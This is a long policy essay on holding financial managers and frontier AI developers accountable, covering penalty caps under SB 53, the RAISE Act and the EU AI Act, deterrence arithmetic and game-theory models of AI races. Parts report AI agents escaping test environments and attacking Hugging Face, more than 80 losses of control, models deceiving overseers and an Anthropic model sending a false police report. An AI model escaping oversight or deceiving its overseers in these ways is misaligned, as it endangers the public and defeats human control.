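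In October 2026, the FCA and PRA published detailed proposals that would abolish certification, which covers about 139,000 people, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). The FCA expects the package to cut firms' annual costs of £434.5 million by about 53%. For some senior roles, including head of internal audit and chair of the risk committee, firms would check candidates themselves and notify the regulators instead of waiting for approval. Chief executives and finance chiefs would still need approval. The regulators plan to bring in the changes in the second half of 2027, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026).

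Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate* records one member of the House of Lords describing the plans as part of the dismantling of the reforms that followed the 2008 crash. Lawyers warned that allowing firms to vet their own candidates could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*.

The proposals would do little to weaken the threat to senior managers. Managers whose appointments firms only have to notify to the regulator would owe the same duty to take reasonable steps, and firms would still have to report disciplinary action against them. The proposals would probably weaken accountability more below senior management, because firms would no longer need regulatory references for staff who used to be certified. An employee who creates fake accounts at one bank might then find it easier to get a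 job at another.

### Other ways to make managers answerable

Ireland and Australia have adopted regimes similar to the British one, while the United States relies on narrower laws.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What the authority has to show | Main personal sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, since 2016 | Senior managers in finance | The firm broke a rule and the manager did not take reasonable steps | Unlimited fines, bans |
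| Ireland, since 2024 | Senior executives of banks, insurers and some investment firms | Much the same | Fines of up to €1 million, bans |
| Australia, since 2024 | Directors and executives of banks, insurers and pension funds | The manager did not act honestly, carefully or with reasonable steps | Loss of deferred bonuses, disqualification |
| US certification of accounts, since 2002 | Chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies | For a criminal conviction, the manager knew the report was false | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison |
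| US food and drug law | Managers with authority over the violation | The manager could have prevented or corrected it and did not | Up to a year in prison for a first offence, fines |

Ireland's law also lets the Central Bank of Ireland pursue a manager directly. The bank previously had to establish a case against the firm first, so a firm that settled slowly protected its executives.

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime disciplines executives through their pay. Firms must defer at least 40% of an executive's variable pay for at least four years, and cut it if the executive fails in their duties. Executives cannot be fined just for breaching those duties, although they can be penalised for helping the firm break the law. An earlier version for banks was in force when Westpac agreed to pay A$1.3 billion for breaching money-laundering law. The regulator investigated whether Westpac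 had also broken the accountability rules, and closed the case in 2021 without taking action.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the collapse of Enron, requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts. The heaviest penalties require proof that the executive knew the report was false and acted wilfully. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive tried under the law. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but the jury acquitted him in 2005. Facebook's 2019 order with the FTC similarly requires Mark Zuckerberg to certify the company's privacy compliance every quarter.

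Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in food and drug law, prosecutors need only show that a manager had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and did not. They do not have to show that the manager knew of it. John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, was fined $250 because rats had contaminated food in a warehouse, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975. In 2015 a court sentenced two egg producers to three months in prison after their eggs caused a salmonella outbreak.

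Convictions under the doctrine have not always changed a company's conduct. In 2007 three Purdue Pharma executives pleaded guilty under it over the company's misleading claims about OxyContin, and paid a total of $34.5 million. Purdue pleaded guilty again in 2020, to conduct that began in 2007. The company's owners, who were not among the three executives, had kept control after the first case.

### Evidence that liability changes behaviour

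The best evidence on bankers' liability comes from the nineteenth century. *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880. When a national bank failed, its creditors could make shareholders, who usually included the managers, pay up to the face value of their shares on top of what they had already invested. Under the old marriage laws, a wife's money became her husband's, so his creditors could take it too. Reforms then protected the wife's property, but only in new marriages. Two bankers in the same job could therefore have very different amounts to lose, depending on whether they had married before or after the reforms.

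Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital, were more likely to break lending rules and more often rolled over bad loans to hide losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. Koudijs and his co-authors found no sign that the extra risk brought more investment to the surrounding counties.

The comparison is persuasive because few people would choose a wedding date to protect themselves from a bank's creditors. Managers who married later were also younger, which might make them bolder, but the states changed their laws at different times, which helps separate the effect of age from that of the law. It is harder to tell whether the result applies today. Those bankers lost money automatically when the bank failed, and nobody had to prove what they had known. A British regulator has to investigate for years and then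 show that a manager acted unreasonably. The study therefore supports personal liability that is close to certain, rather than the remote threat that British managers face.

In modern studies, it is harder to separate the effect of liability rules from the kind of firm that chooses them. In 2001 Nevada changed its law to protect directors and officers from nearly all shareholder claims except those over intentional misconduct. Michal Barzuza and David Smith found that companies incorporated there were 30% to 40% more likely to publish accounts they later had to correct. But companies choose where to incorporate, and Barzuza and Smith thought Nevada mostly attracted those whose managers wanted protection. They found only some evidence that the law itself made reporting worse.

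Clawbacks, which let a company take back pay it has already awarded, have a similar problem. Lilian Chan and her colleagues found that companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily later had to correct their accounts less often. In a later study, they found that managers at such companies manipulated the accounts less but raised short-term profits in other ways, such as cutting research spending. A personal sanction for one kind of misconduct can shift managers to another that it does not cover.

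Since late 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to recover executives' bonuses that were based on wrong accounts, even if the executives were not at fault, and may not insure the executives against the loss. The rule would not have affected DuPont's executives, because the company accurately reported its profit from polluting.

Boards can choose to go further. Wells Fargo's board cancelled or took back about $69 million from John Stumpf, the chief executive during the fake accounts scandal, and about $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches. A federal regulator later banned Stumpf from banking for life and fined him $17.5 million. Unlike the bank's $185 million in penalties, these sums were large enough to matter to those who bore them. But the board acted only after the scandal became public, so the sanctions depended on detection, just as fines do.

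### When the company pays to protect its chief

Managers who fear personal liability may use the company's money to escape it. In a Delaware lawsuit, Facebook shareholders alleged that the FTC had originally intended to name Zuckerberg as a defendant, and that the board agreed to a much larger penalty to keep him from being named. They put the company's real exposure at roughly $100 million, which would mean it overpaid by about $4.9 billion.

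Chopra, one of the two FTC commissioners who voted against the settlement, thought $5 billion was probably too little. He and the shareholders could both be right, because he compared the penalty with Facebook's gain and they compared it with what a court might have ordered. If the shareholders were right, the FTC gave up a threat that worried Zuckerberg more than the payment it got in return.

Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Facebook, so an overpayment of $4.9 billion would have cost him about $640 million through his shares, with other shareholders bearing the remaining 87%. The usual objection to corporate fines, that managers barely feel them, is therefore weaker at companies whose founders still own a large stake.

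The trial began in July 2025. The shareholders sought about $8 billion from Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers. The two sides settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified. The settlement, made public that November, was for $190 million, about 2% of the claim. No court decided whether the allegation was true. Directors' insurance normally covers settlements of this kind, as it did at Wells Fargo, so the sum is weak evidence of what the defendants themselves lost.

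In Britain, a financial firm may not pay a fine that the FCA imposes on one of its managers, or buy insurance against it. The firm can still pay for the manager's lawyers and offer higher salaries to people who take on the risk. A higher salary weakens deterrence less than an indemnity does, because the manager receives it whether or not they break the rules, and so still loses money if fined.

### Scapegoats, proof and caution

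A company might respond to personal liability by blaming a manager who was not at fault. Naming responsible managers in advance makes this harder, because the firm cannot choose whom to blame afterwards. But the named manager may not have had the most power over the decision. At TSB, the only manager regulators fined was Abarca, who was responsible for the supplier that built the new system, although the bank's whole leadership had backed the move to it. He may have been the right person to punish, but the case shows how assigning responsibilities in advance can narrow the blame for a shared decision.

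Proving fault is hardest in the largest organisations, where a senior manager relies on reports that have passed through many people. According to JD Supra, Hunter's case was unusual because he had at various times done some or all of the work of the chief executive, the finance chief and the head of risk. At a bank with 200,000 employees, different people would hold those jobs, and each could say they had reasonably trusted the others.

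Holding managers accountable is harder when software makes its own decisions. The Mills Review, a 2026 report on AI in British retail finance, credited the regime with discouraging firms from treating sanctions as a "priced risk", according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). But it also warned that when an AI system acts within broad limits and people only monitor it, a manager may struggle to show that they took reasonable steps or that humans had meaningful control. It called for clearer guidance from the regulator. Without that guidance, the regulator might blame a manager who could not have known better, or be unable to blame anyone.

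Firms also argue that personal liability makes managers too cautious and drives away talented people. Several told HM Treasury that the regime deters candidates from abroad, particularly Americans, but they also blamed slow approvals and the rules on deferred pay. These firms would benefit from a lighter regime and gave no numbers. The PRA heard concerns that firms might choose candidates who resembled earlier ones because they seemed easier to get approved. It also reported that the initial nervousness had faded as managers became familiar with the rules.

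That calm may partly reflect good habits and partly how rarely the regulators punish anyone. If managers fear a regime less, it will put off fewer good candidates but also deter less misconduct.

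## What the law can charge a frontier AI developer

The main laws written for frontier AI developers penalise the company, not its managers, so deterrence depends heavily on the largest penalty an authority can impose. California and New York set that maximum as a fixed number of dollars, while the European Union ties it to revenue.

### The maximum penalties

| Law | Main duties | What can trigger a penalty | Who enforces it | Maximum | In force |
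|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days | Not publishing, not reporting, or breaking the framework | Attorney General, in court | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Almost the same, but report within 72 hours | Any breach of these duties | Attorney General, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
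| RAISE Act, registration | File details of owners and contacts, and renew them every two years | Operating a frontier model without a current filing, or filing false information | Department of Financial Services | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid fees | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Document general-purpose models; for the most capable, also assess and reduce serious risks | Breaching these duties, giving misleading information, or refusing access or an ordered fix | European Commission | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 |

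After California passed SB 53, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither requires any particular safety test. New York's Attorney General can also seek a court order against a developer, whereas the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines.

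Both laws require a developer that loses control of a model to report it only if harm follows, such as death or injury, or if the model deceives its overseers in a way that shows materially greater risk. Developers would therefore have no duty to report many escapes by AI systems, and can't be penalised for keeping quiet about them.

The EU's fines are the only ones in the table that grow with the size of the developer. However, Article 101 allows only fines, not the daily payments that the Commission can impose on large platforms under other laws. If a developer ignores an order to fix a problem, the Commission has to adopt a new decision to fine it again. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, which a developer would probably fear more than a fine of 3%.

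### The maximums as shares of revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue held at about $50 billion through November, unchanged in two months (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion over a year at the same pace (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026).

| Maximum penalty | Share of OpenAI's annual revenue | Share of Anthropic's annual revenue |
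|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | 0.002% | 0.0015% |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | 0.006% | 0.004% |
| RAISE Act, a whole year without a filing | 0.0007% | 0.0005% |
| Article 101 | About 1% | 0.2% |

These shares are approximate, because the two companies count revenue differently and no auditor has checked OpenAI's run rate. Quarterly figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited too.

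A fixed maximum penalty takes the largest share of revenue from the smallest developers it covers. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, but 0.002% for OpenAI. New York's daily charge for failing to register is $1,000, which OpenAI takes in in less than a second.

### Why a turnover cap lags behind a growing firm

Anthropic's share is so low in the last row because Article 101 uses the previous year's turnover. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). In 2026 the Commission could fine it at most 3% of the 2025 figure, or about $138 million. For a company with steady revenue, 3% of a year's turnover is eleven days of sales, but Anthropic took in $138 million about every 18 hours in the third quarter.

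If a firm's turnover grows by a factor of k in a year, a cap of 3% of last year's turnover equals 3%/k of this year's. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI's turnover nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter, so its cap is about 1% of this year's turnover.

The table below applies the rule to Anthropic, assuming that the company earns as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third.

| Year of the fine | Turnover the year before | Maximum fine | Share of revenue in the year of the fine |
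|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, if Article 101 had applied | $0.39 billion | About $17 million (€15 million) | 0.4% |
| 2026 | $4.59 billion | $138 million | 0.3% |
| 2027 | About $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 3% if revenue stays the same, 1.5% if it doubles |

The maximum fine rises about elevenfold between December 2026 and January 2027. In competition cases, EU courts read similar wording to mean the year before the Commission's decision, not the year before the violation. If they read Article 101 the same way, a slow investigation would raise the cap on a growing firm. For example, if a developer broke the rules in 2026 and the Commission decided the case in 2028, the cap would depend on the developer's 2027 turnover. Using the previous year's turnover would therefore protect a growing firm mainly from quick fines, which the Commission rarely imposes.

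### Higher maximums that lawmakers dropped or proposed

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have tied penalties to the cost of training a model. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes SB 53 as the state's second attempt to regulate the largest AI companies, following that veto.

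A penalty based on training cost has an advantage over one based on turnover, because a developer can spend heavily on a model before earning anything from it. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. This implies a total of about $18.8 billion, which covers running models for customers as well as training them. If a twentieth of that had gone into training one model, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of about $94 million for a first violation and $282 million for a later one. However, the developer holds the training cost records and could dispute which experiments count as part of training the final model.

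New York, like California with SB 53, cut its maximum penalties before its law took effect. The legislature first passed the RAISE Act with maximums of $10 million and $30 million, and the changes agreed with Governor Hochul cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

Several proposals would charge by the day instead. In 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying. A developer that did so for a year would owe at least $365 million, or 0.7% of OpenAI's current revenue. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have also proposed daily penalties. So have New York legislators, in a follow-up to the RAISE Act that would require a company officer to certify compliance.

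Daily penalties would matter most for duties that a developer can neglect for months, such as publishing a safety framework. They could also apply to a single false statement if the law treated the violation as continuing until the developer corrected the statement.

### The first allegations under SB 53

SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety rules and requires it to follow them. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026 by not following its own rules. In May, OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to assess every new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to place the model in one of three risk tiers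 for each kind.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning a tier to any of them. It published evaluations under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It also said that the new framework only explains how its existing practices match specific regulatory requirements.

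That explanation is hard to reconcile with the promise of tiers, if Forlini describes the framework correctly. Either way, the potential penalty is small. If a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million, about half an hour of OpenAI's revenue. If it counted each of the four missing assessments for each model, the maximum would be $12 million, about two hours of revenue.

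Because SB 53 penalises broken promises, a developer can also reduce its exposure by promising less. OpenAI could remove the tiers from its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework would still have to cover the topics the law lists, but OpenAI would decide the detail.

The public may not learn whether the Attorney General is pursuing such an allegation. Fortune (2026) reported that his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation after an earlier complaint, in February, about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53.

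The European Commission has begun by asking developers for information. Article 101 of the AI Act lets it fine a developer up to 3% of turnover for incomplete or misleading answers. For OpenAI, the maximum would be a few hundred million dollars.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its AI agents' attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another under a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances. Both laws are much older than SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Neither claim is brought under SB 53, though such a claim would have been the largest test yet of a law written for frontier AI. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business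 practices in general, so prosecutors could in principle still use a breach of SB 53 as evidence for the first claim.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public when it said that it tested its models in secure environments with constant monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. It has also told the Attorney General's Office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

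A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. In his nuisance claim, which doesn't depend on what OpenAI said, Bonta argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to internet users outweighs the testing's value to society.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the return of money it acquired unfairly, disgorgement of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

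A penalty of $2,500 is 400 times smaller than the maximum under SB 53, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. These are three possibilities for the two named defendants together:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $3.5 million |
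| Each person who saw a misleading statement | 1 million (invented) | $5 billion |

California courts have sometimes accepted very large counts of violations. In 2020 a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 270,000 violations, and an appeal court upheld $302 million of it. But Bonta would first have to persuade the court that OpenAI's statements about testing misled people, and few ChatGPT users are likely to have read them. California bans insurance for such penalties, so OpenAI itself would have to pay whatever the court ordered.

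Disgorgement may recover less than expected. OpenAI did not sell the experimental models whose agents attacked Hugging Face, so it earned no direct profit from those tests. Its gain was the time and money it saved by testing without enough safeguards, which is much harder to measure than profit from sales.

The nuisance claim has no fixed maximum, because a court can order a defendant to remove the danger at its own expense. In 2014, a California judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead paint from homes. They settled for $305 million in 2019, after an appeal reduced the amount. A court order to test models more safely could also cost OpenAI more than the penalties if it slowed development.

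### OpenAI's answer, and a suit against the whole industry

In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the Attorney General.

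The reply helps somewhat against the nuisance claim, since a court might hesitate to condemn testing practices that the whole industry shares. It is much weaker against the deception claim, because other labs' problems don't affect whether OpenAI's statements were true. OpenAI and the state also disagree about how open the company has been. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the attacks. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

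Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had also sued under the Unfair Competition Law, naming Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at more than one company, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits ask only for a court order, because private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under that law. They must also show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which may be difficult because their main complaint is about harm that has not yet happened.

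## What scale of penalty could deter a developer in a capability race

A developer that skips a routine filing saves some staff time, while one that leaves out a safety measure to release a model before its rivals could gain billions. The table shows the fine that would cancel the gain from each violation, calculated by dividing the gain by the chance of punishment. All the gains and chances are illustrative.

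| Violation | Gain | Chance of punishment | Fine that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sending a routine risk summary | $100,000 | 90% | $111,000 |
| Training on for 11 days instead of pausing to repair security | $250 million | 25% | $1 billion |
| Hiding an embarrassing incident during a funding round | $1.4 billion | 25% | $5.6 billion |
| Releasing a model early without adequate safeguards | $14 billion | 25% | $56 billion |
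| The same early release, with weaker detection | $14 billion | 10% | $140 billion |

California's $1 million maximum is ample for the missing risk summary, because a regulator knows when one is due.

OpenAI's finances allow a rough estimate of what a pause costs. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $227 million a day. OpenAI paused training for 11 days that autumn, and at that rate it would have spent about $2.5 billion over the period. If a tenth of that money was wasted because training had stopped, the pause cost about $250 million.

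Reporting a serious incident takes little time, but it could frighten investors at a bad moment, and often only the developer's own staff know that anything happened. A small fine works for routine paperwork because a firm gains little by skipping it and is almost certain to be caught. The same fine is less likely to deter a developer from hiding a serious incident, because the developer has more to gain and a better chance of escaping detection.

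### A shortcut worth 1% of OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI sought new funding at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Suppose leaving out safeguards let it release a model some months early, and the lead added 1% to that valuation, or $14 billion. To cancel the gain, the fine would have to be $56 billion if the chance of punishment is 25%, and $140 billion if it is 10%. The smaller fine equals about 17 months of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter pace, and the larger equals three and a half years.

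No existing law for frontier developers comes close to a $56 billion penalty. California would have to prove 56,000 violations at $1 million each to reach that sum. The EU's maximum fine for OpenAI in 2026 is roughly half a billion dollars, less than a hundredth of that amount.

OpenAI is not quite in the deterrence trap, where the fine needed to deter a firm exceeds everything it has. If a shortcut adds a share x to a developer's value and the chance of punishment is p, the fine has to be x/p of that value. Here x/p is 4% or 10%. A developer is in the trap only when x is larger than p, as with a breakthrough that doubled its value. But most of OpenAI's value is investors' hope of future profit. To pay $140 billion in cash, it would have to raise more than the $122 billion it raised in March, the largest funding round on record, and give all of it to the government.

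The 1% is also impossible to verify. The first part of the round closed in November at $1.25 trillion, $150 billion below the valuation OpenAI had wanted, after technology shares fell. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* puts the valuation it first sought at $1.5 trillion. A gain of $14 billion would be undetectable among movements of that size, so an authority could hardly prove it in court.

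If better detection raised the chance of punishment to 70%, the necessary fine would fall to $20 billion. Outside inspectors could help raise that chance, and so could private claims, which don't depend on one prosecutor having time to bring a case. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two US bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking.

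### What a race adds

A developer gains from a race before it pays the fine. If OpenAI paid six years after the early release, the fine would have to grow from $56 billion to $99 billion to keep its deterrent value at a 10% discount rate, and from $140 billion to $248 billion at the lower chance of punishment. A fast-growing developer may still find the larger fine easier to pay by then than the smaller one at release. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and at about one and a half times that in November.

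Investors may also be willing to finance the violation, because shareholders can lose only what they put in, while a lasting lead over rivals could multiply their stake. They have little reason to fear the part of a fine that exceeds the company's value.

A fine may be impossible to collect after a catastrophe, so only developers that took the risk and avoided disaster could pay. An authority therefore has to penalize developers for missing safeguards, whether or not harm has followed.

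Rivals matter too, because they can take customers from a developer that stops to run more tests. Game theorists have studied this part of the problem in the most detail.

### How a race rewards unsafe development

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers need a certain number of rounds of work to reach a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one saves that cost and moves faster, at speed s, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything. Developers who finish together share the prize. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more.

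The table shows the payoffs when unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and carries a 50% risk of disaster. It leaves out the small earnings during the race and sets each developer's payoff to 1 when both are safe.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 1.5 | 0.75 |

An unsafe developer facing a safe rival wins the whole prize instead of half, and wins it sooner. Winning this way is worth 3, but the developer loses everything half the time. Each developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but if both are unsafe, each gets only 0.75, less than if both had been safe.

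Han et al. divide races into three zones by the risk of disaster, p. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), developers are collectively better off being safe when the risk is above 33% (p > 1 − 1/s). But the population settles on safe development only when the risk is above 78% (p > 1 − 1/(3s)). Between these thresholds, regulation makes everyone in the race better off. Below 33%, it makes them worse off because the gains from extra speed outweigh the losses from occasional disasters.

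That lower threshold depends on whose losses are counted. In the main model, the developer that causes a disaster bears its cost. If the disaster also cost the public as much as that developer stood to win, the threshold would fall from 33% to about 17%.

The model already contains something like a fine. In each round, the authorities may discover an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing from that round. This deters unsafe development in a long race, where yearly earnings matter more than the distant prize, but not in a short one. In one example, the prize was worth 100 for every round of work and ordinary products earned 4, and unsafe development still dominated even with a 50% chance of discovery in every round. A fine capped at a share of turnover has the same weakness, because the cap depends on current revenue and the developer is competing for something much larger.

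The payoffs in the table also show how large a fine would need to be. If punishment were certain, a fine above 0.5 would keep a developer safe when its rival is safe, and a fine above 0.75 would do so when its rival is unsafe. If nobody can collect from a developer after a disaster, both thresholds double to 1 and 1.5, because an unsafe developer survives to pay only half the time. Deterring a developer therefore takes a fine only two thirds as large when all its rivals obey the rule as when they ignore it.

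### Slowing a developer instead of charging it

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added developers who punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them. Punishing also slows the punisher. In the middle zone, punishment reduced unsafe development even when the punisher lost as much speed as its target, and the strongest slowdown worked best. These results held when unsafe developers also risked losing a round's earnings.

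Where the risk of disaster was low, however, effective punishment suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited the group. Helping safe developers go faster avoided this, but worked only if the help added more speed than the helper lost. Han and his co-authors recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high. That advice is hard to apply to frontier AI because people disagree about how high the risk is.

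*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022), a review of this research, describes a variant that avoids the problem by punishing only developers that promised to be safe and then broke their promise. SB 53 resembles this variant, but its weakness is that a developer can respond by promising less.

These are all simplified models of a race between two kinds of player, with invented numbers and no courts, investors or appeals. They cannot be used to work out how many billions a fine should be. But they give a reason to think that a sanction that slows a developer down could work in a short race where a sanction on its income would not.

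### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A small penalty can fail to deter, and *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) argues that a weak standard can be worse than none. In its model, one company builds a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue. If the regulator sets a minimum only for the company that adapts the model, the builder can leave the safety work to that company.

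The next table works through their simplest version, in which safety is the only feature customers pay for. It assumes that the two companies split revenue equally and have the same costs.

| Rule | Safety added by the builder | Safety added by the adapter | Final safety | Builder's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Final product must reach 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
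| Builder must reach 1.2 and final product 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The 1.9 minimum is below the level of safety the companies would have chosen without it, yet safety falls because the builder now knows that the adapter has to do the safety work. When each company has its own minimum, both earn more than they did without rules, because neither can leave the safety work to the other.

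The model assumes that everyone obeys the standard, so it does not cover small fines that developers ignore. It also leaves out rival developers. It is mainly a warning against regulating only the businesses that use frontier models.

### Sanctions other than cash fines

If no court is likely to order a $56 billion fine, authorities need a sanction that either imposes an equal loss on the developer in another form or takes away the lead it gained.

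| Sanction | Who could impose it | How fast | Cost if it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine tied to spending on computing | A court, under a new law | Years | The state repays it with interest |
| Fine paid in shares | A court, under a new law | Years | The state returns the shares, perhaps at a different value |
| Mandatory insurance | A legislature, with insurers setting the price | Before release | High premiums delay harmless models |
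| Blocking or withdrawing a model | The European Commission; in the US, the government through export controls | Days | Customers lose the product and the developer loses time |
| Limit on training compute | A regulator, under a new law | Days to order, months to have an effect | The developer falls behind its rivals |

Under California's vetoed SB 1047, the highest penalty for a model that cost $1 billion to train would have been $300 million. If a developer stood to gain $14 billion from a violation and had a 25% chance of being punished, the penalty would have to be $56 billion, or 56 times the training cost, to cancel the gain.

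A fine in shares suits a company that is valuable but short of cash. John Coffee, who named the deterrence trap, proposed in 1981 that convicted companies issue new shares to a fund for victims. At OpenAI's November valuation, $56 billion in shares would be about 4.5% of the company and $140 billion about 11%. No money would leave the business, so the fine would not hurt employees or customers, and the existing owners would bear the whole loss. The fund would have to sell the shares fairly quickly, or the state would own part of a company it regulates.

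Insurance makes a developer pay for risk before anything goes wrong, which helps when the harm would be too large for the developer to cover afterwards. Suppose a shortcut raises the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. A fair premium would rise by $1 billion, and a developer with $14 billion to gain would pay it. On Becker's view, which weighs the gain against the harm, that is the right result. If the shortcut raised the chance by two percentage points, the premium would rise by $20 billion and the developer would drop the shortcut. So the case for a fine as large as $56 billion depends on believing that the harm is likely to be large, or that the gain from such a shortcut should not count. However, no insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim, and insurers have almost no past disasters from which to estimate the odds.

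### Blocking a model

A government can stop a model far sooner than it can collect a fine. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their release, over an alleged way to bypass their safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, including American customers, and claimed it had no other way to comply. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after it stopped, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. If the order was a mistake, a court could not give Anthropic those weeks back, whereas Intel recovered its fine with interest.

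Export controls were not written for this purpose, and members of Congress have proposed more specific powers. According to Crowell & Moring, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".

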